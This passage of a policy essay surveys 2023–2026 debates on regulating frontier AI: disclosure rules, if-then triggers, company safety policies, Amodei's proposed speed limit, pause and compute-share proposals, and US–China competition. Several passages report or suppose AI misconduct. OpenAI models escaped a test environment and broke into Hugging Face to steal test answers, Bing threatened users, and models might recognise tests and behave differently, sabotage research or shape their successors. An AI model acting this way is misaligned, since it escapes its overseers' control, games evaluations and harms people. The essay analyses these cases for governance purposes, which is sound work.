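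Casper and colleagues argue that existing evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since the documents could be used against them in court. Casper and colleagues also point out that the article did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to technology companies.

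Their main distinction is between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Thin evidence can be a good, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly.

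They list 15 goals for such rules. Under nine of them, developers would register their frontier models and document each model's basic specifications, internal and independent risk assessments, plans for reducing risk, monitoring after release, security, use of computing power, and shutdown procedures. Two more would open these documents to officials and (with sensitive parts removed) the public, and let courts use them to compare a company's practices with those of its peers. The last four are a government AI institute, labels on AI-generated content, whistleblower protection, and incident reporting. Much of this matches Winter and Bullock's list.

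By July 2025, when Bommasani and a somewhat larger group restated their case, the two sides largely agreed on gathering evidence. The group wanted governments to require more disclosure from major AI companies, encourage testing before release, monitor harms afterwards, and protect independent researchers from legal threats. It acknowledged that the tobacco industry had exploited scientific uncertainty to delay regulation, which had been one of Casper and colleagues' main warnings. It also listed its members' industry ties.

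The two groups still differ on thresholds. Bommasani's group warns against relying only on training cost or computing power to decide who must disclose. Casper and colleagues agree that these are poor measures of risk, but reply that if a process rule covers the wrong company, the only harm is some unnecessary paperwork. That defence works when a threshold is too low, but SB 1047's was too high, so a company like DeepSeek could have built a powerful model without having any duties under the bill.

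The larger difference concerns risks that have never materialised. Bommasani's group wants policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. Casper and colleagues fear that any approach tied to existing evidence will neglect harms that are hard to measure or have no precedent. They note that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded. Both sides would require companies to provide more information and would want good reasons for a government to impose a pause. They would disagree if a government had searched properly for evidence of a catastrophic risk and found nothing conclusive, but neither side says what the government should then do.

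### A request for the means to slow down

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes an open letter to the United States government that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed in late July 2026. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a test. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.

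The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. It says society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Its only request is that the government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" to pace automated AI development. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

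The signatories disagree about what should come next. In comments collected in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Dean Ball of OpenAI says he doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the letter is too mild, complains that its phrase "emerging risks" could refer either to today's security failures or to the end of humanity. Thezvi agrees that the wording is ambiguous but defends it because it allowed more people to sign. The drawback is that, although more than a thousand people signed in favour of building the capacity to slow AI development, it is hard to tell how many of them would vote to use it.

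The letter also asks for more than Winter and Bullock do. Their tools mostly let a government see what companies are doing, whereas a slowdown across several countries requires each to check that the others are complying. In response to the letter, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends developing verification technology faster, among other measures, so that countries that distrust each other could make agreements. They aren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm, so they recommend only measures that are cheap or clearly useful even if automated research turns out to be safe. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that a bad implementation "can make things worse", as quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*.

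### Objections to building capacity

Libertarians worry that a government with new powers will find reasons to use them, and Bullock (2026) says he can't promise that nobody will abuse them. He and Winter reply that most of the tools they propose only gather information or improve skills, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies. Casper and colleagues add that if reports lead to restrictions, it will be because the evidence persuaded policymakers. This assumes that policymakers read the evidence fairly, but an official who already wants to restrict a company could pick out the most alarming report.

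Recent events suggest, however, that withholding capacity from the government doesn't prevent restrictions. Nolan reports that the Trump administration restricted frontier models for two months in the summer of 2026, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. The administration used older powers to do this, without the reporting and evaluation system that Winter and Bullock recommend.

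Another objection is that unelected officials would update definitions and rules. An agency can act faster if it skips public consultation, but then the public can't comment. The Supreme Court has also limited how much rule-making Congress can delegate. Winter and Bullock accept that flexibility and democratic control often conflict. They would limit what Congress delegates and keep the agencies answerable to Congress and the White House. They also argue that an unprepared government is more likely to end up with something far less democratic, such as a crash programme in which the state takes over AI development.

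Accountability to elected officials, which Winter and Bullock offer as a safeguard, could weaken the capacity they want to build. A reader of AI Frontiers, which published Bullock's piece, pointed to a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission. The president can now fire commissioners at will, and the reader thought this would make it very difficult to build up an expert staff.

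A government could also use its capacity to entrench itself or punish opponents. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government misused powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. They suggest requiring officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They also argue that some capacities, such as skill in safety testing, make a government better at protecting citizens without making it much better at threatening them. Public disclosure informs both the government and its critics, while confidential reports and classified tests inform only the government. Watney would therefore also strengthen Congress to oversee how the executive branch uses AI.

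Winter and Bullock don't fully answer the complaint that they never say when a government should use its new capacity. They say only that it should act if it becomes clear that regulation is needed to address an intolerable risk. Another AI Frontiers reader objected that optionality "assumes you'll know when to exercise the option". People who disagree today about whether AI is dangerous will probably also disagree about whether that moment has come, and a company facing a pause would have a strong incentive to deny it. Winter and Bullock mention rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met, but they don't propose any conditions. Fist and colleagues think any plan for pacing should start by specifying the thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks.

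## The case for fixing in advance what will trigger action

Winter and Bullock leave open when a government should use its new capacity. Supporters of triggers would decide this in advance by naming a condition and the action that must follow if it occurs. They hope that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on what to do if a particular sign of danger appears.

### Agreeing before the sign appears

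Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, calls such promises if-then commitments. In the standard form he gave them in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they aren't ready. For example, a company might promise that if a model could guide a novice through building a biological weapon, the company would give nobody outside access until it had made that help very hard to extract. A sceptic who thinks no model will ever manage this gives up little by agreeing.

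A pause can also depend on a trigger fixed in advance. In March 2023, an open letter called for an immediate halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Some safety researchers preferred a conditional pause, in which developers would stop improving their models once one reached a set score on standard tests of dangerous abilities, such as copying itself to new computers and keeping itself running. Developers could resume after showing that the danger would not arise.

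A later pause would give researchers stronger models to study. It would probably meet less opposition, since nobody would have to give up something they already do, and people might accept a longer pause once tests had shown something alarming. But a conditional rule is harder to explain than a ban and easier for companies to game. People who expected laws and treaties to take years also warned against waiting for the trigger before starting to negotiate.

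In the worked example, two officials who put the chance of danger at 10% and 60% disagreed about waiting when their government had only a 30% chance of reacting in time. If a trigger raised that chance to 90%, the more worried official's average cost of waiting would fall from 46 to 17.2, below the cost of 20 for a permanent early measure. Her colleague's would fall from 8.5 to 3.7, and both would prefer to wait. But if the trigger gave less than about an 84% chance of reacting in time, the more worried official would do better to push for the measure at once.

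Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades. He would have companies publish rough commitments early and keep improving them, as they do with their products. He asks critics to focus less on missing rigour and more on how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions they list. But if a company can easily revise a commitment to improve it, it can also easily abandon it, and it has the strongest reason to do so when keeping the commitment becomes expensive.

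### The parts of a trigger

A working trigger needs a condition, a way to measure it, someone with authority to declare it met, an action that follows, and a way to end that action. Here is a hypothetical example for a law on models that could attack computers on their own. CAISI, the federal centre that tests advanced models, would run it.

1. **Condition.** With its safeguards switched off, a frontier model breaks out of a sealed test network and takes over a machine outside it in at least 5 of 100 attempts, without human help.
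2. **Measurement.** CAISI runs the test before the company first uses the model internally, and again every three months. It keeps the tasks secret and replaces them every year.
3. **Declaration.** CAISI's director must publish the result within 14 days. If the company refuses access, the condition counts as met.
4. **Action.** From the day of publication, the company may run the model only on isolated computers and only for safety research. It may not use the model to build a stronger one.
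5. **Exit.** The restriction ends when the model, with new protections in place, escapes in no more than 1 of 300 attempts. It also ends after 180 days unless the director publishes reasons for renewing it.

Testing the model with its safeguards off shows what it could do for someone who stole it. Under the rule on refused access, a company gains nothing by keeping the testers out.

Even this fairly precise condition leaves room for error. A model that escapes 3% of the time in the long run would still reach five escapes in 100 attempts about 18% of the time. One with a long-run rate of 8% would fail to reach five about 9% of the time. More attempts would make both errors less likely, but would not help if the model recognised the test and behaved differently.

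Published proposals often leave these details out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's proposal for federal rules and found that it specified the override of state laws far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which the rest of the proposal depended.

### What the companies promised and did

Companies have tried triggers voluntarily since 2023. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that had agreed to publish safety policies had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

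Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to make them safe, and to add stronger protections at set levels of capability. In May 2025 it applied some of those protections because it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It released the model with tighter security and filters.

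In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause without adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. But this exception may cover most situations, since Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

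Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the dropped pledge among his reasons to doubt Anthropic. Amodei replied by listing choices that had lost the company money or time, including holding back its Mythos model and supporting export controls (thezvi, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). These choices are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss. They don't replace the pledge, because Anthropic decided each case as it arose, and outsiders could not have known in advance what it would do.

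OpenAI kept its trigger, and a model reached it. Its Preparedness Framework rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

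In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named it the company's first model at the Critical cyber level. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities.

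The trigger had some effect, since OpenAI interrupted work and released a restricted product. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether the safeguards were good enough for a Critical model. The framework left that judgement to OpenAI's own leadership, advised by an internal safety group.

### How fast is twice as fast?

One of the capability thresholds still in Anthropic's policy concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97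 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

On 5 November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In a separate assessment published after an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Because the interval includes values well below and well above 2, the benchmarks could not establish whether the condition held.

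People therefore had to judge whether the threshold had been met. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On 10 November, shortly before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

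If METR is right about July, Anthropic declared the threshold met almost four months after crossing it. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His second reason would also apply to a government trigger. An inspector could see such evidence in confidence, but the public would then have to trust the inspector.

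### Amodei's speed limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes a different kind of trigger. Amodei still rejects a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes companies can build it safely. But he wants the law to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models.

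AI companies have used models to help build other models for years, for instance by having them write code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and that successor could build the next. Amodei calls this "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and thinks AI may soon be capable of it. He suggests setting a limit before that point, with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for each model with "significantly greater capabilities". During that time, the company could not use the model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

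The condition is simpler than most because it requires showing only that the new model is much more capable, not that it is dangerous. The wait ends automatically after 60 to 90 days unless the agency extends it. But nobody has to learn anything in that time, and without an extension the company may go ahead before testers finish.

The agency would also set capability thresholds, and a company whose model passed one without matching improvements in safety could not train or deploy it. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he doesn't say where the thresholds should lie. The proposal also doesn't put a number on "significantly greater", so the agency would have to resolve the disagreement over how much capability is too much.

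Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei argues in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that no safety incident prompted the delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved.

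The mathematician Olle Häggström finds a 14-day wait for each generation of models absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that humans would lose control after six more generations. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the six waits would add only 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should slow down or stop regardless of what its competitors do.

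The same sum makes Amodei's legal proposal look better. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to roughly 12 to 18 months. In September, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk. But both totals are too high if progress continues during the waits, as it probably would, because researchers could keep using older models. A company that must always use models 90 days old has slightly worse tools, which restricts it much less than stopping for 90 days would.

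Enforcement would also be difficult. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic exempts safety research from its 14-day rule and decides for itself which work qualifies, while outsiders have no log of the jobs that used the new model. Evaluators embedded at Anthropic could in principle check, since Amodei wants them to verify that companies keep their commitments, but thezvi doubts that companies are giving evaluators all the access they promised. According to NDTV Profit, Amodei wrote in September that limits on using AI to improve AI may be easier to get around than tests of how models behave.

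Amodei accepts part of this criticism. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and says the 14 days are an experiment that Anthropic may lengthen. Casar wants a ban on superintelligence, and thinks even a legal speed limit is not enough. Diario TI reports that Charlie Bullock doubts Anthropic's commitment to a law and said its lobbying aimed at minimal oversight. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October gives him some support. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could ask for a model to be halted under the bill, and it would have to convince a federal judge that the model was an immediate danger, likely to kill or badly hurt over 50 people or to do over $1 billion in damage.

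### Bank triggers after 2008

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Banking regulation has also long tested triggers written into law. In the 1980s, American regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. The losses grew, and taxpayers paid about $124 billion. In 1991, Congress reduced the regulators' discretion by creating a system called prompt corrective action.

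The trigger is a bank's capital, the value of its assets minus its debts, which absorbs losses. Under the main measure in force before the 2008 crisis, a bank with capital below 4% of its assets had to limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. If capital fell below 3%, regulators had to go further, for example by making the bank sell new shares or replace its managers. If it fell to 2% or less, they normally had 90 days to close the bank or take control of it.

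Hundreds of banks failed in the crisis. In 2011, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that every bank that had failed since 2008 after going through the process because of low capital had caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. These losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as those from failed banks that had never gone through the process. The same year, the inspectors general of three banking agencies found that regulators had generally closed the weakest banks promptly. So the trigger did stop regulators from keeping hopeless banks open for years, but it seldom led them to act early enough to prevent losses.

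Both reviews pointed out that capital can lag behind a bank's true condition. A bank that lends recklessly to property developers can report healthy profits and capital until the developers stop paying. Other signs, such as the quality of its loans, give earlier warning, and the Government Accountability Office recommended that regulators consider adding triggers based on them. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalized shortly before it collapsed in March 2023, because it did not have to deduct large unrealized losses on its bonds from its capital.

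Anthropic's draft bill would have had a worse version of the same weakness, since a risk of 50 deaths may become provable only shortly before people die. Anthropic avoided some of the lag when it declared its research threshold met, because it relied on what it expected from future models. But forecasts bring back the disagreement that a trigger is supposed to avoid. A company facing a costly pause could produce a more comforting forecast, and a judge would have trouble deciding which forecast was right. A trigger based on a measured ability, like the escape rate in the specimen, is easier to defend in court but may be met too late. A lower threshold would gain time but cause more false alarms.

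Regulators also found ways to keep a bank from falling below a capital threshold. In May 2008, the parent company of IndyMac, a large California mortgage lender, gave it $18 million. The Office of Thrift Supervision allowed IndyMac to count the money as if it had arrived by the end of March. IndyMac therefore still appeared well capitalized and could keep taking deposits through brokers without special permission. It failed in July, costing the deposit insurance fund more than $10 billion. The Treasury's inspector general uncovered the backdating that December.

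The banking agencies would have had to revise a published regulation to change the threshold itself. The Office of Thrift Supervision instead changed the number it compared with the threshold. A company with a voluntary policy doesn't need to do either, because it can rewrite the policy, as Anthropic could when its promise to pause became inconvenient.

IndyMac's regulator also depended on fees from the institutions it supervised, and IndyMac was one of the largest. AI companies have a more direct conflict of interest, because they decide whether they have met their own thresholds. METR could publish its view that Anthropic might have crossed the line in July, but no one had to act on it. Under Amodei's proposed law, government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block a launch or a training run. If companies chose and paid their testers, the testers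 would have a reason to be lenient. In the specimen, CAISI's director makes the declaration, and a president who wanted no restriction could pressure the director or appoint a new one.

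## The case for restricting AI development now

A trigger works only if someone notices in time that its condition has been met. People who want to restrict AI development now doubt that anyone will. Häggström compares an AI company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, going 90 km/h with no idea where the edge is, and he advises stopping the car. In September, he thought Amodei was offering to slow down to about 50 km/h, but after Amodei published the details, Häggström revised that to 85.

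The comparison assumes that there is an edge nearby, and many critics don't believe there is. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who sees "an epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and those who, like him, don't. If Lee is right, there is no edge nearby and the driver has no reason to stop.

### Why they would not wait for proof

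Supporters of an immediate pause fear a permanent harm, whose size would be closer to 1,000 than to the 100 used in the worked example. With a harm that large and a 30% chance of danger, waiting has a lower expected loss than a permanent early measure only if the government has better than about a 95% chance of reacting in time, and hardly anyone thinks Congress is that reliable.

Supporters of restrictions also expect proof to come late. The clearest evidence that a model can escape human control would be a model escaping it, and by then its developer might already be using that model to build the next one.

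Stopping AI development also takes time. Supporters have to win over the public and lawmakers, negotiators have to agree on terms with other countries, and inspectors have to learn where the chips are. Development continues in the meantime, so a pause timed for the last safe moment could come too late. The Trump administration's action in the summer of 2026 is partial evidence against this argument, since it held back the release of frontier models within weeks. But companies could still go on building stronger ones.

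The last argument for restricting AI now is that a first pause would make a second one easier. It would leave behind trained inspectors and a register of data centres. Many people dislike AI but assume nobody can stop it, and after a pause they would have seen a government do it. Those who disagree with this argument expect an early pause to use up the public's patience.

The best-known demand of this kind is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published in October 2025. Its signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. They call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. They do not ask anyone to give up today's models,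 and they do not explain how a government would enforce the ban.

### Turning a ban into a rule

Inspectors cannot measure superintelligence before it exists, so proposed restrictions limit computing power instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), the treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require developers to declare runs above 10²² and get approval for them. The prohibition starts at a tenth of the Sanders-Casar bill's computing threshold.

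The drafters acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would lose money, but they think racing to superintelligence is worse.

*Article VII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty would also require countries to open their data centres to continuous checks by an international agency. These could include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and heat. The agency could also rerun a declared job at its own facility to see whether the operator had described it truthfully.

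### Four ways to slow American companies

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, start with what the United States could do alone. They work at the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. They think the government could slow its AI companies today with almost no preparation, though preparing would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. They wrote their four proposals in under a week and call them tentative.

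The simplest rule is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. The government could require companies to spend all their computing power on running existing models for customers, which would stop their research but not their sales. Cheating would be fairly easy to spot because an auditor would mainly need to see what the chips were doing. Lifland and colleagues see this pause as a stopgap until the government has one of the next two rules ready.

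One proposal sets minimum shares of a company's computing power for outside customers and for safety research. A company might have to use 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else, including training better models. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check that it met these minimums. The company would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety share, so using that share to improve its models would give its discoveries to competitors. Auditors would therefore not have to judge whether a project was really about safety. The government would measure how capable the models were becoming, partly with secret tests, and raise or lower the shares accordingly.

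The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, would also move resources towards customers and new applications, but only once automated AI research crossed a threshold for severe risk.

Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could limit which models a company may use for AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, which is at least three times the wait that Amodei proposes. A nine-month-old model is less able than a newer one to sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own ends. The restriction on each model ends automatically, and the government could relax the general limit over time. But auditors would have to know which models the company used for each piece of work.

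Lifland and colleagues prefer a rule that would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government might require each one to stay below a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. A company with strong evidence of safety could go ahead, and companies would have a reason to agree on safer methods even if these were ten times less efficient. The 1% limit is only an example, but it is loose, since a company that stayed at 1% every month would run a risk of about 11% over a year and 45% over five years. The estimates would also be subjective, and Lifland and colleagues concede that an incompetent or malicious government could do more damage with this rule than with the others.

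### A deal with China

In July 2026, the same group had published a much larger plan, *AI 2040*, in the form of a story (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). They present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without government action, companies would have built it in 2030. The AI Futures Project admits that its imagined governments act "only in the nick of time".

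*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which each country first declares its computing infrastructure. Everyone then stops training new models, and inspectors check that the chips only run existing ones. After long negotiations, training resumes if companies publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. If one government dislikes what it sees in the other's research, the two can discuss a ban. Model weights stay secret because a covert project or a terrorist could use them.

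The leading companies would lose their trade secrets and much of their power, and the plan's writers expect them to oppose it strongly. Even with the slowdown, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The government would share out the gains through a "citizen's dividend".

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review, describes how the restrictions would end. Under the plan, AI capabilities nearly stop rising around 2035 while safety research catches up. Around 2040, people hand control to AI systems they are fairly sure have human interests at heart. This is an odd ending for people who fear losing control, and the reviewer notes that the plan seems to avoid calling the decision wise.

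They considered a complete halt but rejected it because they expect it to collapse within about a decade and start a new race, noting that even the START nuclear treaties collapsed after thirty years. They still think a halt could be the better choice if the deal were stable and studying stronger models did little for safety. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute holds roughly that view. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people working with AI on safety would probably settle on wrong answers, but he thinks the attempt might persuade leaders to shut everything down.

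Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likens the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. The United States could slow down without any foreign leader's consent, but it is unclear what China would do.

### Whether China would take the lead

Trump has rejected calls to slow down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, his former chief AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts.

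In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, examined what would happen to Chinese AI if American companies slowed down. It estimated that China was about 6 to 7 months behind, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American work.

The first figure comes mostly from Epoch AI, a research institute that compares when each country's models reach the same level. A joint American and British government assessment also put one leading Chinese model, Kimi K3, about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. But Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often keep their best models internal for months. ChinaTalk's writer would add two months to the lead to account for this.

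The second figure depends on an estimate by IFP. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, which should produce a lead of about 13 months if past trends hold. IFP thinks that Chinese companies make up about half of this lead through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It calibrated this estimate partly on DeepSeek's published experiments, and ChinaTalk describes the evidence as scarce. Chinese companies also save money by buying training data months after American companies paid far more for it. Some discoveries spread without theft. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that several other companies built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released its first one.

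If this is right, China would slow down too, because it would have less to copy. ChinaTalk considers two policies. Under the first, American companies would keep building models but release them later. The real gap would probably hold and might widen, but AI development would not slow. The second, limiting computing power or automated research, would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

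How much restrictions would shorten the American lead depends on how strict they are. On IFP's figures, a sixteenfold advantage in computing power gives American companies a 13-month lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. A rule that halved the computing power American companies use to improve their models would eventually shorten their lead by about that much. Lifland and colleagues' shares of computing power could shorten it far more. If companies now use half their computing power to improve models, a cut to 5% would remove about 11 of the 13 months.

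The United States would find it even harder to sustain a complete stop alone. On these figures, China would catch up in 7 to 14 months, probably closer to 7, because its companies could keep learning from the American models already on sale.

American companies are also trying to block distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data taken by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Customers who use a model for programming can still see the code it writes and the actions it takes, and programming is the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

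Tighter chip controls could give the United States more time. In November 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring licences for foreign data centres that rent large numbers of advanced chips to Chinese companies. These rentals supply about a fifth of China's computing power, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that the rule could add about six months to the American lead. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule, but Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president has said training of the company's models will slow.

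A larger American lead in AI might not result in a slowdown. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recalls people in Washington telling her that America could slow down once it was further ahead. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, a promise to slow down "when the lead is large enough" doesn't specify when the slowdown would begin.

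People who fear extinction can also reply that a larger harm changes the result of the worked example, where early action was a losing choice because a foreign company would cause the harm half the time anyway. If the harm is 1,000, then at p = 0.3 the average loss is 170 with early action and 300 without it. Early action remains better even if the foreign company would cause the harm nine times in ten. Häggström applies the same reasoning to individual companies, and sides with those who want OpenAI and Anthropic to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". This reasoning fails for someone who thinks Chinese control of superintelligence would be worse than American control, since a slowdown might then increase the harm.

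### Whether progress would jump afterwards

The other main objection to a pause is that chip factories keep running and researchers keep having ideas while it lasts, so developers can train much larger models as soon as it ends. Tom Davidson, a critic of Plan A, calls this the "dry tinder" problem.

Suppose a pause on training lasts three years and computing power doubles each year. On IFP's figures, the chips added during the pause are worth about ten months of progress, which would arrive soon after it ended. The pause would still delay progress by about 26 months, less any gains from better algorithms. The larger problem is that models would then pass quickly through the range where they become dangerous, leaving testers less time to study each one. A pause that lets companies earn money from existing models makes this worse, because they will spend some of that money on chips.

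Plan A would make the stockpile even larger, because it would use the new data centres for safety research. Its safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada, and America would build its in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips before its rival could seize them. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that building so much makes sense only if fast scaling has large benefits, inspections are reliable, and each country would really destroy its chips. The last condition looks especially doubtful, because each government would have to destroy chips worth a fortune in the middle of a crisis.

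A reader who discussed the plan with the AI Futures Project would instead restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. This leaves less hardware available when the restriction ends. Another reader fears that researchers will find an algorithm that needs little hardware, and would restrict what they may publish. Kokotajlo is open to this if there is political will, but warns that the public would find it harder to judge the risks.

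Lifting a restriction in stages would also make the jump more gradual. Officials could do this with the minimum shares by lowering them a few points at a time and testing the resulting models.

### Who would check, and who would end it

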